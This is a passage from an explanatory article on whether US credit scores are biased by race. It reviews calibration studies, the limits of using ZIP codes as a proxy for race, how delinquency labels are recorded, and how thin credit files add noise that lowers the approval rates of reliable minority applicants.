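The limit for a single test of this kind is normally 3.84. The higher limit matches the usual correction for running 17 tests, any of which could fail by chance. That correction suits a search for one unusual band, but it can miss a modest gap across many bands. For Black consumers, 8 of the 34 statistics are above 3.84, while chance alone would produce about two. The statistics do not show the size or direction of the differences.

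The proxy for race is a bigger problem. A later test by VantageScore, published in 2022 with data from 2014 to 2016, also found no bias. Bakker and colleagues repeated it on their own data, assigning race from the racial makeup of each person's ZIP code, and they too found no real gap. Their data show a clear gap when they use self-reported race, so they conclude that the proxy is the main reason for VantageScore's result.

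Using ZIP codes as a proxy for race can hide part of a gap in delinquency rates. In a simplified example, everyone has a score of 650, and 61% of Black people and 47% of White people become delinquent, a gap of 14 points. Half of the people live in a ZIP code that is 80% Black and 20% White, and half in one that is 10% Black and 90% White. The delinquency rates are then about 58% in the first ZIP code and 48% in the second. An analyst who knows people's ZIP codes but not their race counts each resident according to the ZIP code's racial makeup, so a resident of the first counts as 80% Black and 20% White. The estimated rates are 57% for Black people and 50% for White people, a gap of 7 points, which is half the true gap. If the first ZIP code were 40% Black instead of 80%, the estimated gap would be less than 2 points.

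The same proxy can estimate median scores well. In ZIP codes where more than 60% of residents belong to one group, the median score is 602 in Black areas and 737 in White areas, close to the true medians of 604 for Black people and 743 for White people. Someone who checked the proxy against known score gaps would find it accurate but could still miss the gap in calibration.

Correcting for the proxy does not show what happens on any particular loan. VantageScore's 2018 test counted defaults on credit cards and first mortgages, whereas Bakker and colleagues counted serious delinquencies on any account, many of them on phone and utility bills. A person can fall behind on a phone bill and keep paying the mortgage. The economists Blattner and Nelson found no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage lenders may correct for the bias by using information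 beyond the score.

### The Federal Reserve's earlier tests

The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) presents a study that Congress ordered in 2003. The Board's staff linked the credit records of 301,536 people to the race they had reported to the Social Security Administration. They then compared scores from June 2003 with the same people's credit records 18 months later. The three scores tested were TransUnion's TransRisk, the first VantageScore, and one that the staff built themselves.

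For each group, Federal Reserve Board staff compared the share of people whose accounts went bad with the share among everyone who had the same scores. Of the Black people in the sample, 65.9% had at least one account go bad, against 60.3% predicted from their TransRisk scores. For accounts opened during the study, the figures were 21.7% and 18.3%. Black people did worse than predicted on all three scores and all five measures of repayment. One of the scores was the Board's own, so these results are better evidence than Bakker and colleagues' alternative formula that the pattern does not come from one company's model.

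The gaps the Board found are not directly comparable with the 14-point gap that Bakker and colleagues found between Black and White people, because the Board compared each group with the whole population and averaged over all scores.

The staff tested several possible explanations for the gap. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and estimates of income based on neighborhood reduced the unexplained gap for Black people from 5.6 points to 4.7. Ignoring collections and public records that did not come from loans, such as medical and utility bills, reduced it by about 0.1 points. In a separate analysis of new loans, differences in the type of loan and the interest rate explained almost nothing.

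In calibration tests, some groups also did better than their scores predicted. Recent immigrants, for example, had about 5% fewer bad outcomes than expected across all accounts, and over 25% fewer on one measure of new accounts. The scores underrated them because their files were short and looked like those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably.

TransRisk and the Board's own score rated people under 30 too high, but the first VantageScore rated them too low by some measures. The difference came from the label, which is the outcome a score is built to predict. The Board's score predicted whether any of a person's accounts would go bad, while the first VantageScore predicted whether a randomly chosen account would. The second label tends to lower the scores of people with few accounts, many of whom are young.

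The Board also found that using a proxy for race shrinks the measured gaps in scores. On a scale that ranks scores from 0 to 100, the average gap between Black and White people was 28.4 points using self-reported race, but 15.1 points using the racial makeup of the census block, even though a census block is usually far smaller than a ZIP code.

In another check, the staff re-estimated their model on people of a single race, so that no feature could gain weight by standing in for race. Scores hardly changed, so the features in the original model were not proxies for race. This helps explain why the model failed the calibration test. If members of one group fall behind on payments more often for reasons that no feature captures, delinquency rates will differ between groups at the same score. Closing that gap would require a feature that carries the missing information, such as a proxy for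 race.

### Two readings of the results

On one reading, scores understate the differences in risk between groups, so the low average scores of Black borrowers are not evidence of an unfair formula, because a more accurate one would lower them further. Nathaniel Hendren, an economist who worked with Bakker, told Horwich that the score was "understating the true differences in the delinquencies" it tries to predict. The evidence that scores do this for recorded delinquencies is strong, since two studies with different data, scores and decades both found it.

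The other reading is that scores underrate reliable payers in disadvantaged groups. A Black borrower who pays every bill on time is likely to have a lower score than a White borrower who does the same, and may pay more for credit or get none. The evidence for this is also strong. But the gap doesn't by itself show that the score is badly built, because even a perfectly calibrated score would produce such a gap if the groups had different delinquency rates.

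These readings are compatible, and the data support both. People who stress the first tend to care about whether a lender can rely on the score to mean the same thing for every applicant, while those who stress the second care about who is harmed when the prediction is wrong. Bakker and colleagues conclude that the only way to remove both biases is to reduce the differences in delinquency.

That conclusion and both readings depend on the recorded delinquencies being correct. The tests measure only how a score relates to the records. In the earlier example, false entries alone produced a calibration gap between two identical groups.

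At a score of 650, 39% of Black people and 53% of White people had no serious delinquency on record. If the White records are right and the true rates are equal, about 26% of the Black people who really had no serious delinquency would need to have a false one on file to produce this gap. That would be a very high rate of clerical error, though one wrong entry on any account in four years is enough to change a person's label. False entries could also explain only part of the gap, which would require fewer of them.

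Errors of this kind would weaken the first reading, because some of the extra risk would not exist, but they would probably strengthen the second. A reliable payer with a false late payment isn't counted among the spotless payers, and the false entry may also have lowered the person's score. If such entries were more common in Black people's files, the gap between truly reliable Black and White payers would be larger than the measured one. Unreported defaults could have the opposite effect if they were more common among Black borrowers.

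Even accurate records can mislead if the score itself affects repayment. A low score can mean a higher interest rate, which makes a loan harder to repay, so some delinquencies may be partly caused by the score that predicted them. The Board found that loan terms explained almost none of the calibration gap, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but the finding covers only new loans in 2003 and 2004. Bakker and colleagues leave the question to future research.

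## What a recorded delinquency measures

Most of the tests above count a person as a bad payer if any account on the credit file becomes seriously delinquent. The delinquency can be a missed mortgage payment or a forgotten phone bill, and some groups have more of one kind than the other.

### Household bills, medical bills and loans

Young Americans fall seriously behind on household and medical bills more often than on loans. Bakker and colleagues found that 36% of Black 30-year-olds in 2020 had a non-medical collection (a debt other than a medical bill that a company has passed to a collector) over the previous two years, and 24% had a medical one. Another 15% were seriously late on a credit card, 14% on a student loan and 10% on a car loan. Almost none were late on a mortgage, partly because few people that age have one. Most of the non-medical collections were phone, TV, electricity and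 gas bills, with an average balance of about $984.

Over four years the shares are larger and differ greatly by race. The table gives the percentage of 30-year-olds in each group with at least one entry of each kind.

| Entry on file in the past four years | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any account 90 or more days late | 36% | 73% | 50% | 20% |
| Any collection | 28% | 63% | 40% | 12% |
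| Medical collection | 18% | 36% | 22% | 6% |
| Non-medical collection | 18% | 49% | 30% | 8% |
| Phone or utility collection | 11% | 35% | 19% | 5% |

Black 30-year-olds are twice as likely as White 30-year-olds to have a medical collection, and three times as likely to have a phone or utility collection. The racial gap is therefore wider in a label that counts phone and utility bills than in one that counts only medical bills. Collections also vary with parental income. Among people from the poorest quarter of families, 54% have a collection, compared with 14% from the richest quarter.

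Dropping all collections would not close the gap. If every collection counts as a serious delinquency, about 10% of Black 30-year-olds and 8% of White ones have a serious delinquency but no collection. They make up 28% of the Black 30-year-olds without a collection and 11% of the White ones. The gap in loan delinquency among all 30-year-olds could be larger or smaller, because many people with collections are also late on loans.

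Outsiders can't tell exactly how much collections affect the labels that scoring companies use to train their models. VantageScore 4.0 no longer uses medical bills as a feature, but the researchers' delinquency measure still counts them.

Counting a delinquency on any account also gives people with more accounts more chances to be recorded as delinquent. This probably explains little of the racial gap, since Black 30-year-olds have 10 accounts on average and White 30-year-olds have 11. But the types of account differ. As of 2020, among people who had opened an account by age 20, the first was a student loan for 56% of Black people and 33% of White people. Servicers must report federal student loans, so a late payment on one is especially likely to appear in a credit file.

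### Who reports, how late, and for how long

A phone or power company usually reports nothing while a customer pays. The account reaches the credit file only when the company writes off the bill and a collector reports it. One unpaid phone bill can therefore turn the label bad, even after ten years of paid bills that did nothing to improve it. A 24-year-old on a parent's phone plan can't have a phone bill in collections, which may make young people whose parents can afford to keep paying look like better credit risks than they are.

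Missing reports can also make a label too favorable, because defaults on payday loans often don't appear in credit records. According to Bakker and colleagues, 6.9% of Black adults and 2.3% of White adults said they or a family member living with them had taken out a payday loan in the past year. If a similar share of these loans ends in default in each group, the records miss more defaults among Black borrowers. The label would then understate the racial gap, though probably not by much, because few people use these loans.

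For a credit card, "90 days late" has a fairly fixed meaning. A collection has no fixed timing, because the phone company or hospital decides when to hand over the debt. Two customers with the same unpaid bill can get different labels if one company waits longer than the other. For loans, the exact threshold seems to matter less, since the calibration gaps stayed much the same under milder definitions of delinquency.

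The size of the gap between groups depends on the length of the window. Among people who scored 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of White people became seriously delinquent within four years. If the risk of a first delinquency were constant over time, the two-year figures would be about 38% and 27%. The gap would shrink from 14 points to about 10, although the ratio between the two rates would grow. A longer window also gives bureaus more time to attach someone else's debt to a file.

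Under the usual definition, catching up on missed payments does not remove the delinquency label. Ana caught up on her credit card after missing four due dates, but she has the same label as someone who never paid. Her lender had to wait and make a few phone calls, while the other person's lender lost the whole balance. Ignoring eventual repayment could work against people with unstable incomes, such as seasonal workers, who fall behind and then recover. It probably isn't the main source of the racial gap. When Bakker and colleagues kept only people whose income stayed within 10% of the previous year's from 2004 to 2008, the Black–White gap in serious delinquency was 36 points, against 37 in the full sample. Their income data are annual, though, so they miss a bad winter followed by a good summer.

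Finally, the rules for what goes on a credit file change over time. Since 2023 the bureaus have chosen to leave out medical collections under $500. A person with an unpaid $400 hospital bill could count as a bad payer in the 2020 data and a good one today without having done anything differently. Gibbs and colleagues warn that researchers who use the bureaus' summary figures can mistake a change in reporting for a change in behavior.

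### Does an unpaid phone bill predict a missed car payment?

A car lender wants to know about the car loan. The recorded label answers a broader question, and a simple formula connects the two. Suppose that the files have no errors and that the car lender reports to the bureau. Anyone who defaults on the car loan then has a recorded delinquency, so for each group $G$

$$P(\text{car default}\mid G)=P(Y=0\mid G)\times c_G,$$

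where $c_G$ is the share of people with a recorded delinquency who default on the car loan itself. If $c_G$ is the same in both groups, the label exaggerates the level of risk but gets the ratio between groups right. If it differs, the ratio is wrong as well. At a score of 650, the Black and White default rates on car loans would be equal if $c_G$ were 23% lower for Black borrowers, since $0.47/0.61=0.77$. That could happen if more of their delinquencies were phone bills.

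Bakker and colleagues state that their interpretation depends on an assumption, which in their model of lending is that people default on a new loan if and only if they fall behind on existing debts. Competing lenders who pay 5% for funds and recover half of what is owed on a bad loan would then charge 40% to someone with a 50% chance of delinquency. If only one delinquency in five led to default on the new loan, the rate would be about 10.5%. A lender can correct this sort of error by checking its own past loans, but its average default rate at each score combines the groups and so hides any difference in $c_G$ between them.

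There is good evidence that the label carries over to other accounts to some extent. Repayment on different types of account is highly correlated. In the Federal Reserve Board's tests, Black borrowers also did worse than predicted on newly opened accounts, and ignoring non-loan collections barely changed the unexplained gap. The tests used data from 2003 and 2004, but they are the most direct check available on whether household bills create the calibration gap, and they found that the bills mostly do not.

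On the other hand, people may pay their most important debts first. Someone who needs a car to get to work has a strong reason to pay the car loan before the cable bill. That would fit Blattner and Nelson's finding of no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. Some causes of delinquency are also specific to the type of debt. In North Texas, people are more likely to take out large car loans and fall behind on them. People who grew up in places like that are more likely to fall behind on car loans as adults, even after researchers account for local delinquency on credit cards and student loans.

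A phone bill in collections probably helps predict repayment on most loans, though less on a mortgage than on a credit card. Measuring $c_G$ properly would require data that link self-reported race to the outcome of each loan and that follow people with and without household collections who borrowed at the same score.

### Entries that mislead

Some collections belong to someone else or were never owed. The Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2012 that 5% of consumers had credit report errors serious enough to hurt their access to credit, according to Gibbs and colleagues. The estimate is old, covers all kinds of error and has no breakdown by race, but it gives a rough sense of scale. By the earlier calculation, about 26% of reliable Black borrowers would have to have a false delinquency to produce the whole gap at a score of 650. If 10% of reliable Black borrowers and 5% of reliable White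 borrowers had one, the true delinquency rates would be about 57% and 44%, and the gap would be 12.5 points instead of 14. False entries at those rates would harm many people but leave most of the gap in place.

Medical bills raise a different problem, because an entry can be accurate and still be a poor measure of willingness to pay. People don't choose when they fall ill, and a bill can go unpaid while the patient, the hospital and the insurer argue over who owes it. Wu (2025), in *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports*, published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, estimates that about 15 million people have medical debt on their credit reports. The article describes such debt as often "unplanned, unavoidable, and unaffordable". It also cites a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer agency, which found that medical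 debt lowers credit scores by too much. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Millions of Americans have medical debt* (2026) consider medical debt a growing risk even for insured people. A label that counts medical bills therefore partly measures health and insurance coverage. At age 30, the share of people with such an entry is twice as large among Black people as among White people.

Relief programs can shift the delinquency label in either direction. In 2009 the government introduced a program that lowered mortgage payments for struggling homeowners, but the reporting system had no code for it, so lenders reported people who were paying the new, agreed amount as making partial payments. This lowered their scores until the industry created a code. In 2020, Congress required lenders that agreed to pause payments because of the pandemic to keep reporting an account as up to date if it had been up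 to date before the pause. Lenders can also flag the accounts of people hit by a natural disaster, and some scoring models then ignore the late payments.

These protections cover loans much better than household bills. A homeowner with a paused mortgage kept a clean record, but a renter who fell behind on the electric bill did not necessarily get the same protection. In 2020, White people aged 35 to 42 had about $101,000 in mortgage debt on average and Black people the same age had about $33,000, so mortgage relief hid more potential delinquencies among White people. The pause on federal student loans probably hid more among Black people. There seems to be no published estimate of the net effect by race. The protections can't have changed the figures from Bakker and colleagues much, because their last snapshot is from June 2020, three months after the law passed.

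A delinquency can also be real but partly caused by the terms of the loan. In a Federal Reserve survey, Black borrowers paid 2.3 percentage points more interest on car loans than White borrowers with the same income. The comparison doesn't control for credit scores, so discrimination may account for only part of the difference. On a five-year, $20,000 loan at the White average of 5.4%, an extra 2.3 points adds about $22 a month. That probably wouldn't cause many defaults, since the economist Alexander Bartik and colleagues gave people $1,000 a month for three years and found no significant effect on delinquencies. A higher car payment might still push some people into default, but it seems unlikely to produce a gap of 37 points.

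The least studied possibility is that companies and collectors treat customers differently after a missed payment. One customer might get a reminder and a payment plan, while another is sent to a collector after two months. No available study measures how long phone companies, utilities or hospitals wait before handing over a debt, by customers' race or income. Different treatment matters more for these bills than it might for loans, because the company's decision to hand over the bill creates the bad label.

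### Evidence that much of the gap is real

Surveys, which don't rely on bureau or collector records, also show a gap between Black and White people in missed payments. This suggests that faulty records don't cause most of the recorded gap. In the Federal Reserve's survey, Black respondents were 18.5 percentage points more likely than White ones to report missed payments. In an online survey of about 700 people aged 22 to 30 by Bakker and colleagues, Black respondents were 11 points more likely to report missing a loan or bill payment in the past year than White respondents with the same education and similar family and hometown backgrounds. The survey gaps are smaller than the recorded gap, but this doesn't show that half of the recorded gap is false. People may forget or hide missed payments, and the surveys ask about any missed payment in a year rather than a 90-day delinquency in four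 years.

The comparison looks different for Hispanic people. The Federal Reserve's survey shows a gap of 3.5 points between Hispanic and White respondents, while the credit files show a gap of 14 points at age 30. The survey covers loans but not household bills, which may fully explain the difference. Less accurate matching of Hispanic people's records could also contribute, and the survey doesn't show how much each factor matters.

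Bakker and colleagues then asked how much of the recorded gap comes from differences in money. Let $r_i$ be 1 if person $i$ had no serious delinquency from 2004 to 2008, and let $y_i$ be the person's income rank. They write

$$r_i=\alpha y_i+\omega_i,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta r=\alpha\,\Delta y+\Delta\omega,$$

where $\omega_i$ stands for everything else that affects repayment and $\Delta$ is the difference between two groups. Moving up one percentile in income goes with a 0.35-point higher chance of repaying, and White people in the sample ranked about 16 percentiles above Black people. Income therefore accounts for about 5.5 points of a 37-point gap, or 15%. Replacing average income with each person's exact path through the income distribution, year by year, raised this to 19%. Adding survey data on savings and net worth, available for about 7,200 people, raised it to 33%. Across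 the racial, class and hometown gaps, they conclude that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35%.

The researchers say "at most" because people with higher incomes tend to have other traits that help them repay, such as more education, and the estimate of $\alpha$ picks up some of that. But the true share could exceed this bound, because a single survey measures wealth imperfectly, and such errors make wealth look less important than it is. The share also rises to 36% of the Black–White gap and 45% of the gap by parental income when the researchers look at delinquencies in people's thirties and use income over 17 years. They suspect that later income partly reflects other traits, but it could also be a better measure of how well off someone really was.

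The gap persists among people who could easily pay. Of those in the sample whose household income was above $300,000 in every year from 2004 to 2008, Black people were 37 percentage points more likely than White people to have a serious delinquency. That group has only 4,100 people, but the gap was still 22 points in the much larger group with incomes above $100,000. A household with an income this high probably had the money to pay an overdue phone bill. The missed payment could reflect habits, or a bill that went to an old address. The unexplained part, $\Delta\omega$, contains both, so the small role of income is not in itself evidence that the records are right.

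Bakker and colleagues studied families who moved once between counties and compared children who moved at different ages, and so spent different amounts of their childhood in the new county. Each extra year in a county where delinquency is 1 percentage point lower reduces the child's own delinquency rate as an adult by about 0.02 points. They found no such pattern for moves before birth or after about age 25. By this estimate, childhood exposure accounts for about 52% of the differences in delinquency between hometowns. The figure is 50% when they compare siblings, who share parents but were different ages at the move. Income in adulthood explains at most 11% of the effect.

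Delinquency rates differ greatly by where people grew up. Among White people from low-income families, 64% of those who grew up in Indianapolis had a serious delinquency, compared with 33% of those who grew up in Brooklyn. Horwich, citing an earlier version of the research, reports that growing up in Bergen County, New Jersey, instead of Baltimore raised the chance of a clean record by 10 percentage points.

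These results are evidence against one kind of record error. If collectors in some counties were quicker to report, moving to a new county at 30 should affect a person's record, and it doesn't seem to. The evidence isn't conclusive, because children who arrive young may also be more likely to stay and so deal with local companies for longer. It is also mostly about hometowns. After a move, Black and White children's outcomes each shift toward those of their own group in the new county, which suggests that place shapes part of the racial gap, but the study includes no estimate of how much. If children grow up in different places because of past discrimination, the resulting gap is historical bias that the credit file records correctly.

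Bakker and colleagues also argue that discriminatory pricing is an unlikely cause of the early gaps. They accept that discrimination exists where loan officers have discretion, and cite a study by Butler, Mayer and Weston, which found that Black and Hispanic applicants for car loans were 1.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than comparable White applicants. But the delinquencies that open up the gap in people's twenties are mainly on phone and utility bills, whose terms are generally the same for every customer, and on student loans, whose terms the government mostly sets.

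This is a strong argument against pricing as the explanation for the gap, but not against other explanations. Two customers who pay the same rate can still be treated differently after they miss a payment, when the company decides whether to send the bill to a collector. Standard terms also don't ensure that a bill reaches the right address or that a collection is recorded in the right file. The argument is weaker for older borrowers, who owe more on car loans and mortgages, and whose interest rates depend on scores already lowered by early missed phone bills. Most of the recorded gap between Black and White people probably reflects real differences in paying bills on time, but it is less certain how much of that difference carries over to the loan a lender is considering.

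### Other labels in research data

Much of the research on fair lending uses public data sets because credit bureau data are expensive and usually don't include race. The labels in these data sets often measure something other than a 90-day delinquency.

The mortgage data that US law requires lenders to disclose include the applicant's race and whether the lender approved the loan, but not whether the borrower repaid. A model trained on these data learns to predict lenders' decisions. Suppose 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay, and lenders approved 90 of them in group A and 80 in group B. A model that copies the lenders perfectly passes the equal opportunity test, because it approves everyone labeled "approved" in both groups. Yet it approves 90% of the applicants who would repay in group A and only 80% in group B. The test uses the lenders' decisions as the correct answers,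 including any that were discriminatory.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) use a label even further from default in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. They tested a credit-scoring method on surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, where few people have a credit record. The label is whether the person has a bank account, and 14% of those surveyed had one. They present it as a proxy for whether a digital lender would consider the person at all. They chose the data partly because no public African data set on loan defaults also covers gender, education and location.

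The paper acknowledges the drawback of using bank account ownership as the label in its East African data. Someone in a village may have no account because there is no branch nearby, whether or not they would repay a loan. The paper therefore describes the analysis as an audit of who gets through the "eligibility gate", not of default risk. It also uses data on 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, where the label is default in the following month. It reports that the most transparent part of the model contains the people with the highest rates of the labelled outcome in both data sets, and treats this as the same pattern. But a high rate in Taiwan means many defaults, while in East Africa it means many people with bank accounts, who are probably among the better prospects for a lender.

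The German Credit data, a standard test set for fairness methods, cover 1,000 people whom a German bank classified as good or bad credit risks. The usual description of the data doesn't specify how late a payment had to be to make someone a bad risk, or whether paying later changed the classification. The data can't show whether a method that equalizes error rates on these labels would work as well on American delinquencies, because the two labels may not measure the same thing.

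## Thin files and noisy features

Even with a perfect label, a score can misjudge people whose files contain little information about them, or information about someone else, such as a parent. Some people have no file at all, though far fewer than researchers believed until recently.

### How many people lack a usable file

In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 11.0% of American adults, about 26 million people, had no credit file in December 2010. Kambara's correction for the agency in June 2025 cut that estimate to 5.8%, or 13.5 million people.

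The CFPB estimates how many adults have no credit file by subtracting the number of files from the number of adults in census data. Its main mistake in 2015 was using a sample that left out every file containing only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts, so people with those files were counted as having none. A smaller mistake lowered the estimate, because the count included files that contained nothing but a lender's inquiry. Removing those files raises the estimate from 11.0% to 12.0% of adults, and using the complete sample then lowers it to 5.8%.

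Most of the people affected by the correction still had no score. The correction raised the estimated share of adults with a score in 2010 only from 80.7% to 81.6%, because a file with only a collection or a closed account seldom contains enough information to score. A loan applicant with such a file is not much better off than one with no file. In 2010, 18.5% of adults had no file or no score. By 2020 the figure was 12.5%, made up of 2.7% with no file, 5.9% with no recent activity on their file, and 3.9% with too little payment history.

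Bakker and colleagues started from individual people in the census instead of national totals. They found that 91% had a file by age 30 and 92% by age 35, which implies that about three times as many people lack a file as Kambara estimates. They suspect that subtracting one national total from another undercounts people without files, because the file of someone who has moved abroad offsets a resident who has none. Emigration may also make their own estimate of people without files too high. Among 30-year-olds whom the 2010 census counted, 96% had a file, so some of the missing 9% had probably left the country.

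Having a credit file depends little on race or class. Bakker and colleagues found files for 94% of Black 30-year-olds and 93% of 30-year-olds from the poorest fifth of families. Kambara's correction has not yet been broken down by group. If Bakker and colleagues are right, missing files explain little of the difference between groups in access to credit, and what the files contain matters more.

### Less accurate scores for some groups

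In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how well VantageScore 3.0 ranked mortgage applicants by risk between 2009 and 2016. They linked TransUnion files on 50 million people to marketing data and estimated each person's race or ethnicity from their name and address. They combined all minorities into one group and counted the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. Estimating race this way, like using ZIP codes, probably makes the groups look more alike than they are.

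Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how applicants handled other debts. They counted an applicant as defaulting if they fell 90 or more days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within 24 months of applying. This label excludes phone and medical bills, which complicate the usual label.

They checked the method on approved applicants, whose mortgage payments they could see. Of those who defaulted on another debt, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But 65% of those who fell behind on their mortgages had not defaulted on another debt, so a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, overstates the link when it describes the two outcomes as very closely correlated.

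The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who did not default had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 (7% lower) for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 (9% lower) for low-income applicants. Adding 50 points to the score of everyone in a group would not change the group's AUC, so these gaps are a separate problem from scores that are too high or too low for a whole group.

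### The formula or the files

Blattner and Nelson distinguish two possible causes, modeling bias and data bias. Modeling bias means that the formula fits one group badly, either because the features predict default differently in that group or because the formula was trained mostly on data from other people. Data bias means that a group's files contain less information about future default. A lender could fix modeling bias, but not data bias, by training the formula differently.

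To test for modeling bias, they trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 features from credit reports. One method they used was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its AUC for minority applicants was 0.840 when they trained one model for everyone, 0.839 when they trained a separate model for each group, and 0.840 when they weighted the groups equally in training. The AUC gap between the groups stayed just under 0.05 each time. The separate models also relied on similar features, so credit features seem to predict default in much the same way in both groups.

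The files mattered more. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for those who had once been 90 or more days late. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file, based on how long the file was, whether it included a mortgage and whether it showed past defaults. Differences in the mix of file types explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

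Minority and other applicants differ more in past defaults than in how often they have thin files, though the paper uses thin files as its main example. In its data, 53% of minority applicants had once been 90 or more days late, compared with 32% of other applicants. Thin files were less uneven, at 43% of minority applicants and 30% of others. The two groups were about equally likely to have a file that was thin but clean.

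Most of the remaining gap is in clean files, where the score has to predict a person's first default. Among people with thin, clean files, the AUC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report first defaults less consistently for some groups, or that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. They also tested whether unreported payday loans explain the gap, but adding data from a bureau that tracks these loans did not shrink it. If unstable income is the reason, a longer payment history would help only a little.

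### How noise hides good payers

A lender with less information about a group will tend to underrate its most reliable members. Suppose that groups A and B are equally creditworthy. Each person's true quality $\theta$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the lender sees only a signal $s=\theta+u$, where $u$ is random noise with variance $v$. The lender's best estimate is an average of the signal and the group's mean, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance):

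$$\hat\theta=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\,s+1\cdot 0}{\frac{1}{v}+1}=\frac{s}{1+v}.$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.1 in group B, so $v$ is 0.25 in A and 1.21 in B. The lender multiplies signals from A by 0.80 and signals from B by 0.45. Among people whose true quality is +1, the average signal is +1 in both groups, but the lender's average estimate is 0.80 in A and 0.45 in B.

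Now suppose the lender approves anyone with an estimate of 0.5 or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate for people with true quality +1 | 77% | 46% |
| Approval rate for people with true quality 0 | 11% | 16% |
| Approval rate for the whole group | 29% | 23% |

The estimates are calibrated, so people with an estimate of 0.5 have an average quality of 0.5 in both groups. But good payers in B have lower estimates than equally good payers in A, so the lender fails the balance test. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and balance conflict when groups repay at different rates. Here the groups are identical in quality, but unequal noise still causes the conflict.

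Noise can also raise a group's approval rate. If the lender approved everyone with an estimate above −0.5, it would approve 77% of B and 71% of A. Noise pulls every estimate toward the average, so it lowers a group's approval rate when a lender accepts only people well above average and raises it when a lender rejects only the worst risks.

Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give an even simpler example. An employer gives applicants a test that either reveals for certain whether someone is qualified or gives a muddled result that carries no information. The test works for a share $\phi$ of a group. The employer hires everyone who is clearly qualified, nobody who is clearly unqualified, and a share $d$ of those with muddled results. It therefore hires

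$$\phi+d(1-\phi)\ \text{of the qualified}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d(1-\phi)\ \text{of the unqualified}.$$

The difference between these two rates is always $\phi$. If the test works for 80% of one group and 40% of another, no choice of $d$ for each group can equalize both rates, even if the groups are equally qualified. The employer can satisfy equalized odds only by ignoring some of what it knows about the first group.

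In the example of groups A and B, the lender knows how noisy each group's signals are. American scoring models cannot use race, but they can discount a signal when the borrower's file is short. This harms reliable people with thin files in every group, and it does more harm to groups with more thin files.

If a model misses some of the noise, a given difference in scores predicts a smaller difference in default risk for the noisier group. Blattner and Nelson found this pattern, with an extra 50 points going with 53% lower odds of default among non-minority applicants but only 39% lower odds among minority applicants. Their simulations also show that unequal noise can produce a calibration gap if the groups differ in average risk, even when the score's errors average out to zero. Some of the gap in the earlier tests could therefore come from noise. Blattner and Nelson report a calibration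 gap among mortgage applicants in the 2021 version of their paper used here, but Bakker and colleagues, who cite a 2024 version, describe them as finding none.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) finds that noisy features cause unequal errors between groups even when a predictor is trained on unlimited data. Collecting data on more people therefore does not solve the problem. A lender needs more information about each person, which may have to come from outside the credit file.

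### What the noise costs mortgage applicants

Mortgage lenders also look at income, the down payment and other debts, so a noisy score may matter less than in the example. Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender that uses two signals, the credit score and everything else, and estimated how noisy each signal is for each group.

To do this, they needed to know how risky the last applicants to get approved were. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators regularly examine how much banks lend in poorer areas, and banks tend to relax their standards just before an exam. If an exam leads to ten extra loans and three extra defaults, the default rate among these marginal borrowers is 30%. If a lender had no useful information, its marginal borrowers would default as often as its average borrower, so the gap between the two default rates shows how much the lender knows. The marginal and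 average rates were 6.9% and 5.5% for minority borrowers, and 6.3% and 4.2% for other borrowers.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that the variance of the noise in credit scores is 2.46 for minority applicants and 0.50 for others, so the standard deviation is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. The example above uses the same ratio but exaggerates the effect, because in their estimates true risk varies far more than the noise does. A lender that relied only on the score would shrink the signal by about 13% for a minority applicant and about 2% for another applicant.

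Blattner and Nelson calculated how many applicants lenders would approve if scores were equally precise for everyone and each group's true risk stayed the same.

| Applicants | Approved now | Approved with equal precision | Gap now | Gap with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 37.4% | 45.4% | 17.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Low-income | 35.7% | 36.5% | 17.8 points | 17.0 points |

According to the paper's abstract, making scores equally precise across groups could cut disparities for disadvantaged groups by about half. This holds for minority applicants, but the approval gap for low-income applicants would hardly change. Their scores are only 1.2 times as noisy as those of higher-income applicants, so most of their gap comes from other differences, such as higher average risk. The estimates for low-income applicants are also less reliable because the exams had a weaker effect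 on lending to them.

Noise also leads lenders to reject applicants who should qualify. About 10% of the minority applicants whom lenders rejected had a low enough true risk to qualify, compared with 3% of other rejected applicants. If scores were equally precise for both groups, the minority figure would fall to 6%. If lenders used only the credit score, it would rise from 10% to 14%, which is a reason to be wary of automated lending that relies on the score alone.

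These figures depend on a model that assumes perfect competition, leaves out interest rates, and uses mostly refinancing loans to estimate risk at the margin. The model also leaves out the later effects of a rejection. When lenders reject someone because of a thin file, that person gets no new account, so the file stays thin and the next score is just as noisy. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis".

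### Whether a better model can make up for a thin file

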